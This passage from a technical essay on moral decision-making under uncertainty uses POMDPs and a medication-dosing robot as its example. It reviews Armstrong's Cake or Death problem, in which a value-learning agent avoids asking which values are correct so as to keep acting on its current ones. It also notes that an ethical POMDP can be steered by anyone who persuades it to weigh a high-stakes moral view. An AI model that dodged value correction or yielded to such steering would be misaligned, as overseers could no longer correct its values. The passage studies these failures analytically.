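If nobody had any information about the residents' kidneys, checking first would still be right. The omission matters when there is evidence about their kidneys, because the robot can't use it. Bayes' rule only moves probability between states in the model, and every state in this model treats the resident as average. The robot's policy would stay the same even if it read a medical record that mentions kidney failure or saw residents fall ill after double doses. With a kidney variable and an accurate record, the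 robot would average 7.02 instead of 5.92.

Sometimes a designer accounts for an unknown fact in the transition probabilities instead of the hidden state. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* models a dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, can steal some from his neighbour Carla, with a 25% chance that she dies as a result. Much of that risk presumably depends on whether Carla needs the insulin herself, which Hal could find out by phoning her. But the model is an MDP with no variable for Carla's needs, so a phone call could not reveal them or change the risk.

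Systems that learn their rewards from people can do worse than if they chose the option with the best average score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the usual way of learning from choices between pairs of options combines hidden contexts by Borda count, which ranks an option by how often it beats the others, not by how much. Suppose reviewers who know the state of each resident's kidneys compare giving at once with checking first, and the learning system sees only their choices. Nine times out of ten they will prefer giving at once, because it scores 8 and checking first scores 6.82. The system will learn to give at once, which scores -1 on average, even though checking first would average 5.92.

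*Distributional Preference Learning* responds by estimating a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number, so a wide range can indicate a missing variable. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that this method averages over the hidden context separately in each state, so it cannot show which group gains or loses over a series of steps. A dosing robot might find a wide range at breakfast and again at supper without learning whether the same residents are at risk both times.

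### Armstrong's rule for learning values

A designer who is unsure of the standard of value might want the agent to learn that too. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers an agent that has several candidate utility functions and a probability that each is "correct", meaning that it is the one the agent has been programmed to treat as its morality. The agent chooses

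$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{w} P(w \mid e,a) \sum_{u} u(w)\,P(C(u) \mid w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible world, including whatever the agent does and hears in it, $e$ is the evidence so far, and $C(u)$ means that utility function $u$ is correct. The agent scores each world with every candidate utility function, weights each score by the probability that the function is correct in that world, and averages over the worlds its action might lead to.

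Armstrong tests the rule on a deliberately absurd problem called Cake or Death. An agent is evenly split on whether it is right to bake people cakes or to kill them. It can bake one cake, which is worth 1 if baking is right, or cause three deaths, which are worth 3 if killing is right. The wrong act is worth 0. The agent can also ask which act is right before choosing, and the answer will settle the question.

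The "naïve" failure affects a common variant of the rule, which replaces $P(C(u) \mid w)$ with $P(C(u) \mid e,a)$, the probability given only the present evidence and the action. If the agent asks, it expects to bake one cake or cause three deaths, with equal probability. But it scores both outcomes by its current values, which are evenly split, so asking is worth $0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1) + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 3) = 1$. Killing without asking is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, so the agent doesn't ask. Its mistake is to judge its future acts by its current values, even though it will know more about which values are correct when it acts.

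The rule as Armstrong states it avoids this mistake but has a "sophisticated" failure. Suppose the agent has worked out that if it asks, it will hear that cake is moral. The rule doesn't make it conclude that cake *is* moral, so it can stay evenly split as long as it doesn't ask. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, and not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would be eager to ask, and would even give up some utility to do so.

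Armstrong's first remedy is a condition called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. Ordinary beliefs already work this way, since a Bayesian who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. But the condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It also expects that if it asks which is moral, the answer will be the thing it can make only one of. Asking lowers its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, even though the expected probability of each utility function stays at 0.5 by symmetry.

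Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact $h$ as well:

$$E\bigl(P(C(u) \mid h,a)\bigr) = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

This requirement blocks the failure, but Armstrong could not say how to build an agent that satisfies it and suspected it might be too strong to be useful. He turned to an agent that is compensated for every change in its values, so that it neither seeks nor resists such changes. This agent has no motive to find out what is right. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

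### The true utility function as a hidden fact

Abel and colleagues propose to correct both failures by making the true ethical utility function part of the hidden state of a POMDP. The function stays fixed, and only the agent's belief about it changes.

This removes the naïve failure because the reward for baking or killing depends on the true state, not on how the agent currently weights the candidates. It removes the sophisticated failure because the answer to the agent's question also depends on the true state. If the agent is certain that a perfectly reliable companion will say "cake", it must already be certain that baking is right. Similarly, if it is certain it will be told that the moral option is the hard one, it already assigns no probability to states in which the moral option is easy, so it gains nothing by not asking.

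Their version of Cake or Death has a state in which baking is right, a state in which killing is right, and an end state. Asking leaves the state as it was and reveals it. From even odds, the three policies score:

- Bake at once: $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$
- Kill at once: $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$
- Ask, then do what is right: $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$

More generally, if $q$ is the probability that killing is right, baking scores $1 - q$, killing scores $3q$ and asking scores $1 + 2q$. Asking is at least as good as the alternatives for every $q$. But if the agent can't ask, it will kill whenever $q$ is above 1/4. The threshold is this low partly because the example has no penalty for killing when killing is wrong. A penalty of 100 would raise it to about 0.97. The designer has to supply that penalty, because the agent learns which candidate function is correct,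 not what the candidates should contain.

The agent behaves well in this example partly because the companion is never wrong. If the companion were right 90% of the time, asking would be worth 1.8. If the companion were right less than 75% of the time, an agent starting from even odds would kill after either answer, because killing would have the higher expected score even if the companion said "cake".

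Abel and colleagues hope that existing methods will supply more realistic observations. One such method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from what people do. Others learn from people's feedback or instructions. But people's behaviour is evidence of what is right only to the extent that they act rightly, and a designer would need to quantify that extent. Abel and colleagues also leave open who should teach the agent and what it should do when its teachers disagree.

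### Checking the Burning Room example

Their other example, Burning Room, is closer to something a robot might face. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot can see whether there is a fire, but it doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route is safe for the robot but slower, with a 0.05 chance that the object burns in the meantime.

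Fetching the object scores 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one. Losing the object scores -10. Losing the robot scores -20 if the person cares more about the robot and -5 otherwise. Asking the person scores -0.5.

For the case with a fire, Abel and colleagues give a value of 5.7 for the long route. The short route is worth 6.5 if the person cares more about the object and -11 if they care more about the robot. They conclude that the robot should ask and then take the better route. A recalculation from their figures, with even odds and no discounting, gives asking a value of $-0.5 + 0.5 \times 6.5 + 0.5 \times 5.7 = 5.6$, slightly less than the 5.7 for taking the long route without asking. Asking is best only if the probability that the person cares more about the object is between about 0.63 and 0.97, so the advice to ask depends on the prior.

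The printed values also don't fully match the reward table. The 5.7 is $0.95 \times 6$, which leaves out the -10 for losing the object; including it gives 5.2. The 6.5 is $10 + 0.7 \times (-5)$, which assumes the object reaches the person even if the robot burns, but the -11 is $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times (-20)$, which assumes it doesn't. The table below recalculates the example with each assumption applied consistently, again at even odds.

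| Values used | Long route | Short route, object matters more | Short route, robot matters more | Ask, then take the better route | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 5.7 | 6.5 | -11 | 5.6 | Long route |
| Object survives if the robot burns | 5.2 | 6.5 | -4 | 5.35 | Ask |
| Object burns with the robot | 5.2 | -7.5 | -18 | 4.7 | Long route |

If the object burns with the robot, the long route is better whatever the person prefers, so the person's answer would not change which route the robot should take. Whether the robot should ask about the person's values therefore depends on a physical fact about the fire.

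The hidden variable in Burning Room is also a wish, which the person can report. The example supports putting wishes into the hidden state, but only Cake or Death puts the standard of right and wrong there.

Abel and colleagues add that such an agent would not perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are unethical, because their expected utility would be too low. That is true only if the agent's belief already makes their expected utility low. If the Cake or Death agent can't ask, it will kill people even when it believes there is only a 26% chance that killing is right.

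### Whether hidden values are like hidden facts

In *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, Sepielli (2018) calls the view that people should treat moral uncertainty more or less as they treat factual uncertainty "moral uncertaintism". The ethical POMDP implements this view in a machine.

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, uses a pair of cases to argue against treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting. She is 90% sure that the range is empty, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Clearly she should not shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he ought to, but after listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, he gives that view a 10% chance of being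 right. If both cases were modelled as POMDPs with the same probabilities and rewards, the optimal policy would be for Bob to break his promise, as Barbara should. Harman thinks that Bob should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused.

Harman's main argument concerns blame. If people ought to act on their moral beliefs, then someone who is sure of a false moral view does what they subjectively ought to do, and so is blameless. But Harman holds that a false moral view is no excuse, a premise she admits is controversial. Uncertaintists can point to cases like that of Bernard, a slaveholder who is 10% sure that beating his slaves is deeply wrong, and who surely ought to stop. Harman agrees that Bernard ought to stop, but on the grounds that he knows what he is doing to these people and it is in fact wrong.

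Harman holds that what people ought to do usually depends on their beliefs about non-moral facts together with the *true* moral theory. A designer can't simply follow this, since they have to write down some reward and may not know the true theory. Still, Bob's case shows a weakness in the ethical POMDP. Anyone who can get the agent to take a moral view with high enough stakes even slightly seriously can control what it does.

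In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden (2016) suggests why moral uncertainty might differ from empirical uncertainty. A person may have no way of knowing that a bottle of painkillers contains rat poison. But if fundamental moral truths are knowable by reflection alone, as Hedden finds plausible, anyone could in principle know them. If so, an agent should use reflection to find the moral standard rather than wait for observations to reveal it.

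Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, replies that beliefs about facts and beliefs about values are often connected. Suppose I know that my friend Ulrikke is wise and spends her Saturdays on what she judges to be the worthiest cause. My guess about where she is on a Saturday then depends on which causes I think are worthy. Conversely, finding her at a homeless shelter is some evidence that relieving poverty is the worthiest cause, which is the kind of observation an ethical POMDP needs.

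Podgorski also has an example in which ignoring the connection leads to a bad choice. An honest angel with perfect knowledge of good and bad gives Heloise a box and tells her that opening it will cause something good. She can tell from the noise inside that it holds a rare animal, either an azzip or a buzzip. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth -2. On Theory B, the values are swapped. Heloise considers the theories equally likely, and Theory A is true.

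She should open the box. It holds an azzip if A is true and a buzzip if B is true, so opening it is worth +1 either way. But if she uses only her probabilities for the two animals, together with the true theory, opening it scores $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.5$, and she leaves it closed. If she weighs both theories but treats them as independent of the animals, the score is still -0.5. A POMDP handles the case correctly because its belief assigns probabilities to whole states, here pairs of an animal and a theory. This is a good reason to keep facts and values in a single belief if values are in the model at all.

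### The lack of a common unit

Hedden's other objection is harder to answer. The natural rule for moral uncertainty is to maximise "intertheoretic expectation":

$$IE(A) = \sum_i P(T_i) \sum_j P(O_j \mid A)\,V_i(O_j)$$

Here $P(T_i)$ is the probability of moral theory $T_i$, and $V_i(O_j)$ is the value of outcome $O_j$ according to that theory. A POMDP with the standard in its hidden state performs essentially this calculation. The sum makes sense only if all the theories measure value in the same unit, and the theories generally don't determine a common unit. A theory that ranks outcomes and gambles determines its value function only up to a change of scale and zero point.

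The dosing robot has the same problem. Suppose a resident who has definitely not had the dose refuses it. On a welfare standard, giving the medicine scores 10 and withholding it scores -2, as before. On a standard of respecting refusals, giving it scores $-k$ and withholding it scores 0. With even odds on the two standards, the robot should give the medicine if $k$ is below 12 and withhold it if $k$ is above 12. But the second standard only ranks withholding above giving, and any positive $k$ represents that ranking equally well, so the robot could observe the resident for years without learning $k$.

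A careless choice of unit can make one theory irrelevant. Hedden compares Totalism, on which the total amount of happiness matters, with Averagism, on which the average does. Suppose a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If Totalism values a world simply at its total happiness and Averagism at its average, the rule recommends the policy unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% sure of Averagism.

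Hedden considers several ways to fix a common unit and rejects them all. One is to assume that, in any choice, the same amount is at stake on every theory, which rules out without argument that a decision could matter greatly on one theory and hardly at all on another. Another is to work backwards from judgements about what people should do when they are torn between theories. Hedden finds this circular and has few such intuitions to start from.

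A designer may be in a better position than Hedden here, because they can ask residents, families and staff how sure the robot should be that refusals matter before it respects one, and calculate $k$ from the answers. $k$ would then be a decision by those people, not something the robot had discovered, and they could defend or revise it.

Some standards don't fit the formula. An absolute ban on risking a double dose would forbid the robot from ever giving the medicine, because no reading of the log reduces the probability of a double dose to zero. If the designer represents the ban with a reward of minus infinity, even a one-in-a-million chance that the ban is correct will stop the robot from giving anyone their medicine.

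### Voting and other alternatives

If theories have no common unit, a voting procedure might combine them instead. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on maximising expected value across theories and another on treating moral uncertainty as a voting problem. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) turned the voting approach into algorithms and tested them on trolley problems in small grid worlds. The designer sets a credence for each theory, the probability that it is correct, and the theory's influence should depend on that credence rather than on the size of the values it assigns.

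In Nash voting, every theory has the same budget of votes to spend over an episode, and the algorithm multiplies each theory's votes by its credence. Each theory learns to vote in the way that best serves its own values. This led to two problems. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always decided the outcome, however many people the trolley was going to hit. When the agent could let the trolley hit a crowd, divert it towards two people or push one man in front of it, the method essentially never chose to divert it, although that was the natural compromise between a utilitarian and a rule-based theory.

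Their "variance voting" rescales each theory's preferences so that they vary by the same amount on average, then adds them up, weighted by credence. It takes account of the stakes and finds the compromise, but irrelevant options can change its decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that would harm a very large number of people, so pressing it was never the preferred option under either theory. Most of the utilitarian theory's influence then went toward opposing the button, and in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley. No voting method is likely to avoid every problem of this sort, because Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out a deterministic method with all the desired properties.

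Voting also means the agent can no longer ask what is right, which was the main attraction of the ethical POMDP. In Ecoffet and Lehman's approach, designers can change the credences without retraining the agent, but the agent does not revise them from experience. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* uses no credences. The people who approve the system rank the theories, with ties allowed, and the planner picks the policy least likely to end in justified regret, meaning that another choice would have had a lower risk of violating a theory. This needs no exchange rate between theories, but it also leaves the agent nothing to learn about them.

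Large language models, which are trained on human text, are another possible source of moral judgements. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) have a language model play an agent committed to each of five ethical outlooks, such as consequentialism and care ethics. For each outlook, the model divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions. An algorithm merges the five sets of beliefs into a reward that is used to fine-tune a second agent. The fixed total solves the problem of units in much the same way as voting does, and has a similar drawback. The beliefs can show a strong preference for one action over another, but not that far more is at stake in one decision than in another.

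It is also doubtful whether a language model's answers reflect how uncertain moral questions are. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how models and people decided which patient should receive a kidney. Even where people persistently disagreed, the models tended to settle on one recommendation. An agent that treated such answers as observations of the true standard would become far too confident.

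*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) argues that the credence in a moral theory should vary with the situation, and even with the action. In its example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital under military blockade can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. The insulin may save many lives, but only if the blockade lasts, which the robot can't predict well. Szabo and Modgil would therefore give utilitarianism its usual weight when judging the rescue of the patient, but less when judging the rescue of the insulin.

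Szabo and Modgil prove that, for a broad class of methods, this can lead the robot to prefer action $b$ to action $a$ even though every theory ranks $a$ higher. Suppose that $a$ scores 10 on one theory and 2 on another, while $b$ scores 8 and 1. With equal credences, $a$ wins by 6 to 4.5. If the credence in the first theory drops to 0.1 for $a$ only, $a$ scores $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ and $b$ wins with 4.5. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily a flaw.

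The doubt seems to be in the wrong part of the model. Whether the blockade will last is a factual question, and the robot doesn't know the answer. If the designer put that question into the hidden state, a purely utilitarian calculation would also value the insulin less, and no theory's weight would have to change. If the robot lacks the computing power to make a good prediction, the designer can make its belief about the blockade less confident.

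The dosing robot may not need the standard of value in its hidden state. Let $D$ be the penalty for a double dose. At the starting belief of 0.1, giving at once scores $9 - 0.1D$, withholding scores -1.8, and checking first scores $6.92 - 0.01D$. Checking first is therefore best for any $D$ between about 23 and 872, so people who would set the penalty at 50 can approve the same robot as people who would set it at 500. If some would set it at 1,000, withholding scores best by their standard, and people will have to settle the disagreement among themselves.

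## Giving the agent the beliefs it needs

Once the designer has chosen the states and rewards, the dosing robot still needs a probability that the resident has had today's dose, and a way to revise it as evidence comes in. A mistake in either can lead the robot to harm someone even if its rewards are correct.

### How sure the robot has to be

The robot's threshold for giving the medicine is a case of a general rule. Let $G$ be what giving gains over withholding if the resident has not had the dose (12), and $L$ what it loses if they have (100). A robot that can't check should give the medicine if

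$$p < \frac{G}{G+L} = \frac{12}{112} \approx 0.107$$

The threshold depends only on the rewards, while the belief $p$ should depend only on the evidence.

Updates are easier to follow in odds, $p/(1-p)$. In odds, the threshold is 0.12 and the starting belief of 0.1 is 1/9, or about 0.11. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the resident has had the dose divided by its probability if they haven't. Since the log is right 90% of the time, a reading of "taken" multiplies the odds by 9 and a reading of "not taken" divides them by 9.

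| Starting belief | After "taken" | Action | After "not taken" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Give | 0 | Give |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | Give | 0.001 | Give |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Withhold | 0.012 | Give |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Withhold | 0.1 | Give |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | Withhold | 0.143 | Withhold |

One reading can change what the robot does only if its starting belief is between about 0.013 and 0.52.

### A starting belief that evidence can move

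A robot that starts with a belief of 0.01 that the resident has had the dose gives the medicine even after the log shows "taken", because it expects to score about 0.8. If the correct starting belief was 0.1, there is now an even chance that the resident has had the dose, and giving the medicine scores -45 on average. A second, independent "taken" would raise this robot's belief to 0.45 and stop it from giving the medicine. If the robot started from zero, no number of readings would change its belief, so it would always give the medicine.

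A designer might set the probability to zero after watching residents for 100 days and never seeing one take their own medicine. But if residents did so on 3% of days, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in that time. The designer should enter a small positive number, then test whether the robot's beliefs are calibrated. If they are, residents will have had the dose on about a tenth of the days when the robot's belief is 0.1. A few hundred days of pill counts would easily distinguish 0.01 from 0.1. Distinguishing 0.1 from the threshold of 0.107 would take roughly 7,000 days, which is one reason to let the robot check.

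Good evidence can eventually correct a poor starting belief. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, assume that observations are at least somewhat informative at every step. Specifically, if two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of that amount. They compare an agent that has the correct starting belief with one that starts by treating all $S$ states as equally likely. After $t$ steps, the expected difference between the two agents' beliefs is at most $(1-\gamma^4)^t S$. For the dosing robot's log, $\gamma$ is 0.8, so ten independent readings would reduce the expected difference to at most about 0.01. This result doesn't help a robot that reads the log once and then acts, or one that has ruled out the true state from the start.

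### Keeping the whole distribution

A robot that acts only on the likelier state gives the medicine whenever its belief that the dose was already taken is below 0.5, although it should stop at 0.107. Rounding the belief between steps makes the problem worse. If the robot starts with a reasonable belief of 0.1, notes "dose not taken" and treats the note as certain, its belief becomes zero and the next reading can't change it.

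### An honest observation model

The robot also needs accurate beliefs about how reliable its evidence is, including silence. Suppose the log has read "taken", so the robot's belief that the resident has had their medicine is 0.5. The robot asks the resident, who says nothing. The designer assumed that 90% of residents who have had the medicine say so, and that those who haven't never say they have. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, so the belief falls to 0.09 and the robot gives the medicine. If only 30% of residents who have had it would say so, the ratio is 0.7 and the belief should be 0.41, at which giving the medicine scores about -35.

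People differ in how much they report, so a designer can add reporting style to the hidden state. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) does this in a medical triage test, where simulated patients describe their symptoms accurately, exaggerate them, play them down or insist on their own diagnosis. The urgency of a case depends only on the underlying condition, but the agent needs to work out the patient's style to interpret what they say. The best of the seven language models tested put a probability of about 0.80 on the true style by the middle of the conversation, but their errors about urgency stayed roughly flat. Errors fell for several models when they were told which style they had judged most likely, so these models had inferred something useful without using it.

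A robot can also get the observation model wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If the log shows "not taken", the robot's belief that the resident has had the dose should fall from 0.1 to 0.012. If the robot reads the same faulty log again and treats the result as independent, the belief falls to 0.0014. The error doesn't affect this resident, because the robot gives the medicine either way. But for a resident who has usually had the dose by now, the starting belief might be 0.6. One "not taken" reading lowers it to 0.143, so the robot should withhold the medicine, but counting the reading twice lowers it to 0.018, and the robot gives the medicine.

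*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two papers that rely on the same wire report would give him slightly more evidence than two copies of one paper, but less than two papers that had investigated separately. Reports can therefore be partly independent, and Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much weight such reports carry. In their test problems, two sources each make three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The correlation measures how strongly reports from one source tend to be right or wrong together. The table shows the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, as a multiple of the weight of one independent report.

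| Correlation | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 2.91 |

Haiku treated three copies almost as three separate reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol used weights close to the correct ones. Telling the models to count each source once helped Haiku with copies, but it made Opus and Sol worse when the reports were independent, because they discarded good evidence. A designer therefore has to estimate how correlated the errors are. Shao and colleagues told the models the correlation, but a care home would have to find it out, for example by comparing repeated log readings with pill counts.

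### Samples and the states they miss

To update a belief exactly, an agent must store a probability for every state. Thirty yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion states, so many systems use a particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of sampled states called particles. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, the filter moves each particle to a new state drawn from the transition model and weights it by the probability of the actual observation in that state. It then draws a new set from the weighted particles, so that likely states get more copies. The amount of computation depends on the number of particles rather than directly on the number of states. *DESPOT* (2016), a planner that works from sampled scenarios, handled problems with up to $10^{56}$ states.

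A belief approximated by samples can leave out rare states. If a state has probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that $J$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^J$. For a state with 1% probability and 100 samples, this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 460 samples.

The dosing robot has such a state if its designer adds the kidney variable from the previous section. One resident in ten has weak kidneys and one in ten has had the dose, so if the two are independent, both are true with a probability of 0.01. Giving the medicine in that state scores -910. When the belief includes this state, giving at once has an expected score of -1 and checking first has one of 5.92. If the samples miss the state but otherwise fall in their expected proportions, the robot calculates 8.2 for giving at once and 6.9 for checking first, so it skips the check.

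Engineers often monitor a particle filter's effective sample size as a warning sign, since it falls when a few particles carry most of the weight. But it may stay high even when every particle is wrong, because all of them can fit the observation equally badly and so get equal weights. In an example from *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026), eight particles missed the true location in 77% of runs, yet the effective sample size averaged 81% of its maximum.

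Designers can add fresh particles that match the latest observations, a remedy that *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) describes. They can also use importance sampling, which draws a rare state more often than its probability warrants and gives each draw less weight. The robot could draw the dangerous state half the time and multiply the weight of each such draw by 0.02. Importance sampling works only for dangers the designer has thought of. How well the particles represent the belief also matters for safety claims, because *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) bases its statistical statements about safety on the assumption that the particles are samples from the true belief.

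### What a designer can guarantee

Even with a perfect belief, finding the best policy can be very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) reviews the results that bear on moral machines. For a POMDP with a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case. With unlimited steps it is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given score. Golowich and colleagues cite proofs that even finding a policy close to the best is PSPACE-hard in general.

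Belief updates have a similar problem when many variables depend on one another. Stenseke notes that even approximating the probabilities is then hard. One fast approximation exists for networks without conditional probabilities near zero, but a designer who cares about rare disasters needs those values.

Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible is right for a machine that would have to solve every moral problem optimally. But the results concern the worst case, so little follows from them about a particular machine such as the dosing robot, whose problem fits in a small table.

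Researchers have also identified large classes of POMDPs that are easier to solve. Golowich and colleagues show that if observations are informative in a sense they define, an algorithm can find a near-best policy in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, reach the same result under a weaker condition. Some method of guessing the state from the latest observation must be right with at least a fixed probability $\rho$, whatever the state is.

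For the dosing robot's log, $\rho$ is 0.9. Adding a kidney variable that the log doesn't reveal reduces $\gamma$ to zero, so the earlier result no longer applies. But $\rho$ is still 0.45, because a guesser can accept the log's reading and toss a coin to guess the kidney variable. The result for $\rho$ guarantees a good policy for an agent that doesn't know about the kidneys, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find out. Both results also assume that an observation arrives at every step whatever the agent does, whereas the dosing robot sees the log only if it decides to look.

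A designer may want a guarantee that an agent will meet a requirement, such as always eventually returning to a safe state. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies whether the agent has a strategy that does so with probability 1. For many such requirements, this question is undecidable in general, but the paper gives exact algorithms for classes of POMDPs in which the agent almost surely learns the full state eventually. Many moral facts stay hidden from the agent, so a designer can usually offer only a narrower guarantee, with a stated error and on the assumption that the model is correct.

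### Belief trackers for language models

Most language-model agents have no explicit belief. They read a growing record of actions and observations and, as *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) explains, infer the hidden state implicitly when they choose the next action. Samanta and colleagues found that this can go wrong even in a simple task. They showed models with 3 to 70 billion parameters a series of coin flips and had them predict the next one. Smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, and larger ones often became overconfident. These were older open-weight models, and the near-exact answers of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol suggest that newer ones can do much better when given explicit probabilities.

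In 2026, several groups separated the belief from the language model's choice of action. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) puts an ordinary Bayesian filter outside the language model. After each observation, the filter updates the probability of every state and gives the model the resulting list instead of the history. Two histories that support the same belief therefore produce the same prompt, and an operator can inspect the belief at any time. But someone has to supply the transition and observation models, and if they are wrong, the filter's probabilities will be too.

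Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the design on GPT-4o with the tiger problem. They compared it with a version that saw only the latest observation and one that kept notes on its beliefs in ordinary language. Both comparison agents opened a door immediately, relying on a single observation that had an 85% chance of being right. At that level of confidence, opening a door scores -6.5 on average, while listening again scores -1. The comparison agents each succeeded in 32 of 40 episodes. The agent with the filter listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38.

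That result is promising but fragile. In a separate run with the same settings, the filter agent succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes (84%), close to the 80% success rate of the agents without the filter. On a larger problem, finding vulnerable computers in a network with 64 possible states, the scores overlapped too much to show a difference. The paper's plan included six comparison agents, but its budget covered only two.

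Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, use one language model to maintain a list of claims about the world and label each on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", so nobody has to write down the probabilities. A second model uses this list and the latest observation to choose actions. The researchers argue that ordinary text summaries lose the uncertainty by reducing the belief to one estimate. Both models are trained by reinforcement learning, and the first also gets rewards for claims that match the true state of the game.

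Across three kinds of text game, this raised the average success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 58.3% to 72.8%, compared with training the same model to act directly. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 74.0% to 79.3%, although on cooking tasks it fell from 75.5% to 69.0%. A dosing robot would need finer distinctions than a word like "unlikely" provides, since it should give the medicine at a probability of 0.10 and withhold it at 0.11. Its trainers would also have to know which residents had actually received their dose.

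A third design, *Belief at Risk* (2026), has the language model estimate the probability of each state after an observation and uses that estimate in a Bayesian filter in place of the observation model. A parameter below one weakens the evidence to allow for overconfidence. The designer has to check whether the estimate already includes the starting probability, because the filter would then count it twice. Suppose the starting probability that a resident has taken the medicine is 0.1 and the log entry is "taken". The language model factors in how rarely residents take their own medicine and correctly estimates the probability at 0.5. If the filter treats this estimate as new evidence, both states get equal support, the belief stays at 0.1, and the robot gives the medicine.

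### Whether the stakes should change the belief

Philosophers agree that the robot needs good evidence before giving a medicine that could seriously harm someone, but they disagree about whether moral stakes also raise the standard for *believing* something. Moral encroachment, as Gardiner defines it in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, is the view that a belief takes more evidence to justify if it might wrong a person or group. Evidentialists hold that only considerations of evidence and truth can justify a belief.

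Gardiner discusses someone who concludes that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant, because most women who work there are. In a well-known real case, a woman mistook the historian John Hope Franklin for a member of staff at his own club. Suppose that 91% of the Black men in the building were staff. A 91% chance of rain would be more than enough to justify believing that it will rain tomorrow, but many people think the woman should not have believed that Franklin was staff.

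In a POMDP, raising the stakes increases the evidence needed to act but doesn't change the belief. If the penalty for a double dose doubles to 200, the threshold for giving the medicine falls from 0.107 to $12/212$, or about 0.057. At a belief of 0.1, a robot that can't check should then withhold the medicine. If the designer also raised the belief to 0.2 because a double dose is so dangerous, the danger would be counted twice. A nurse who used the inflated number to decide whether the resident had missed a dose would be misled, and using it would be reckless if the resident's life depended on getting the medicine.

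A defender of moral encroachment can reply that the view is often about outright belief, not probabilities. The robot has no outright beliefs, but it might write "resident has taken own dose" in a care record. Writing this is an action, so the designer can set a penalty for a false entry and derive how probable the claim must be before the robot records it. Some philosophers extend moral encroachment to probabilities, and this version conflicts directly with the POMDP.

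Basu combines moral encroachment with the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone. On this view, the woman's belief wrongs Franklin even if she says nothing, and a penalty on her actions would not cover that wrong. Gardiner thinks we can explain what is morally wrong with such beliefs without changing the standard of evidence, by looking at the wider understanding they belong to. For example, Franklin's race may have led the woman to ignore how he was dressed or what he was doing. Evidentialists could also criticise that as a failure to use the evidence.

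Critics also point out that if moral considerations can raise the amount of evidence a belief needs, they should sometimes lower it too. A teacher might then have to believe a student's serious accusation on evidence that would normally be too weak. This is a strong reason to keep the stakes out of a robot's beliefs. Its designer can test a probability against outcomes only if it was meant to predict them.

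### Using group statistics for one person

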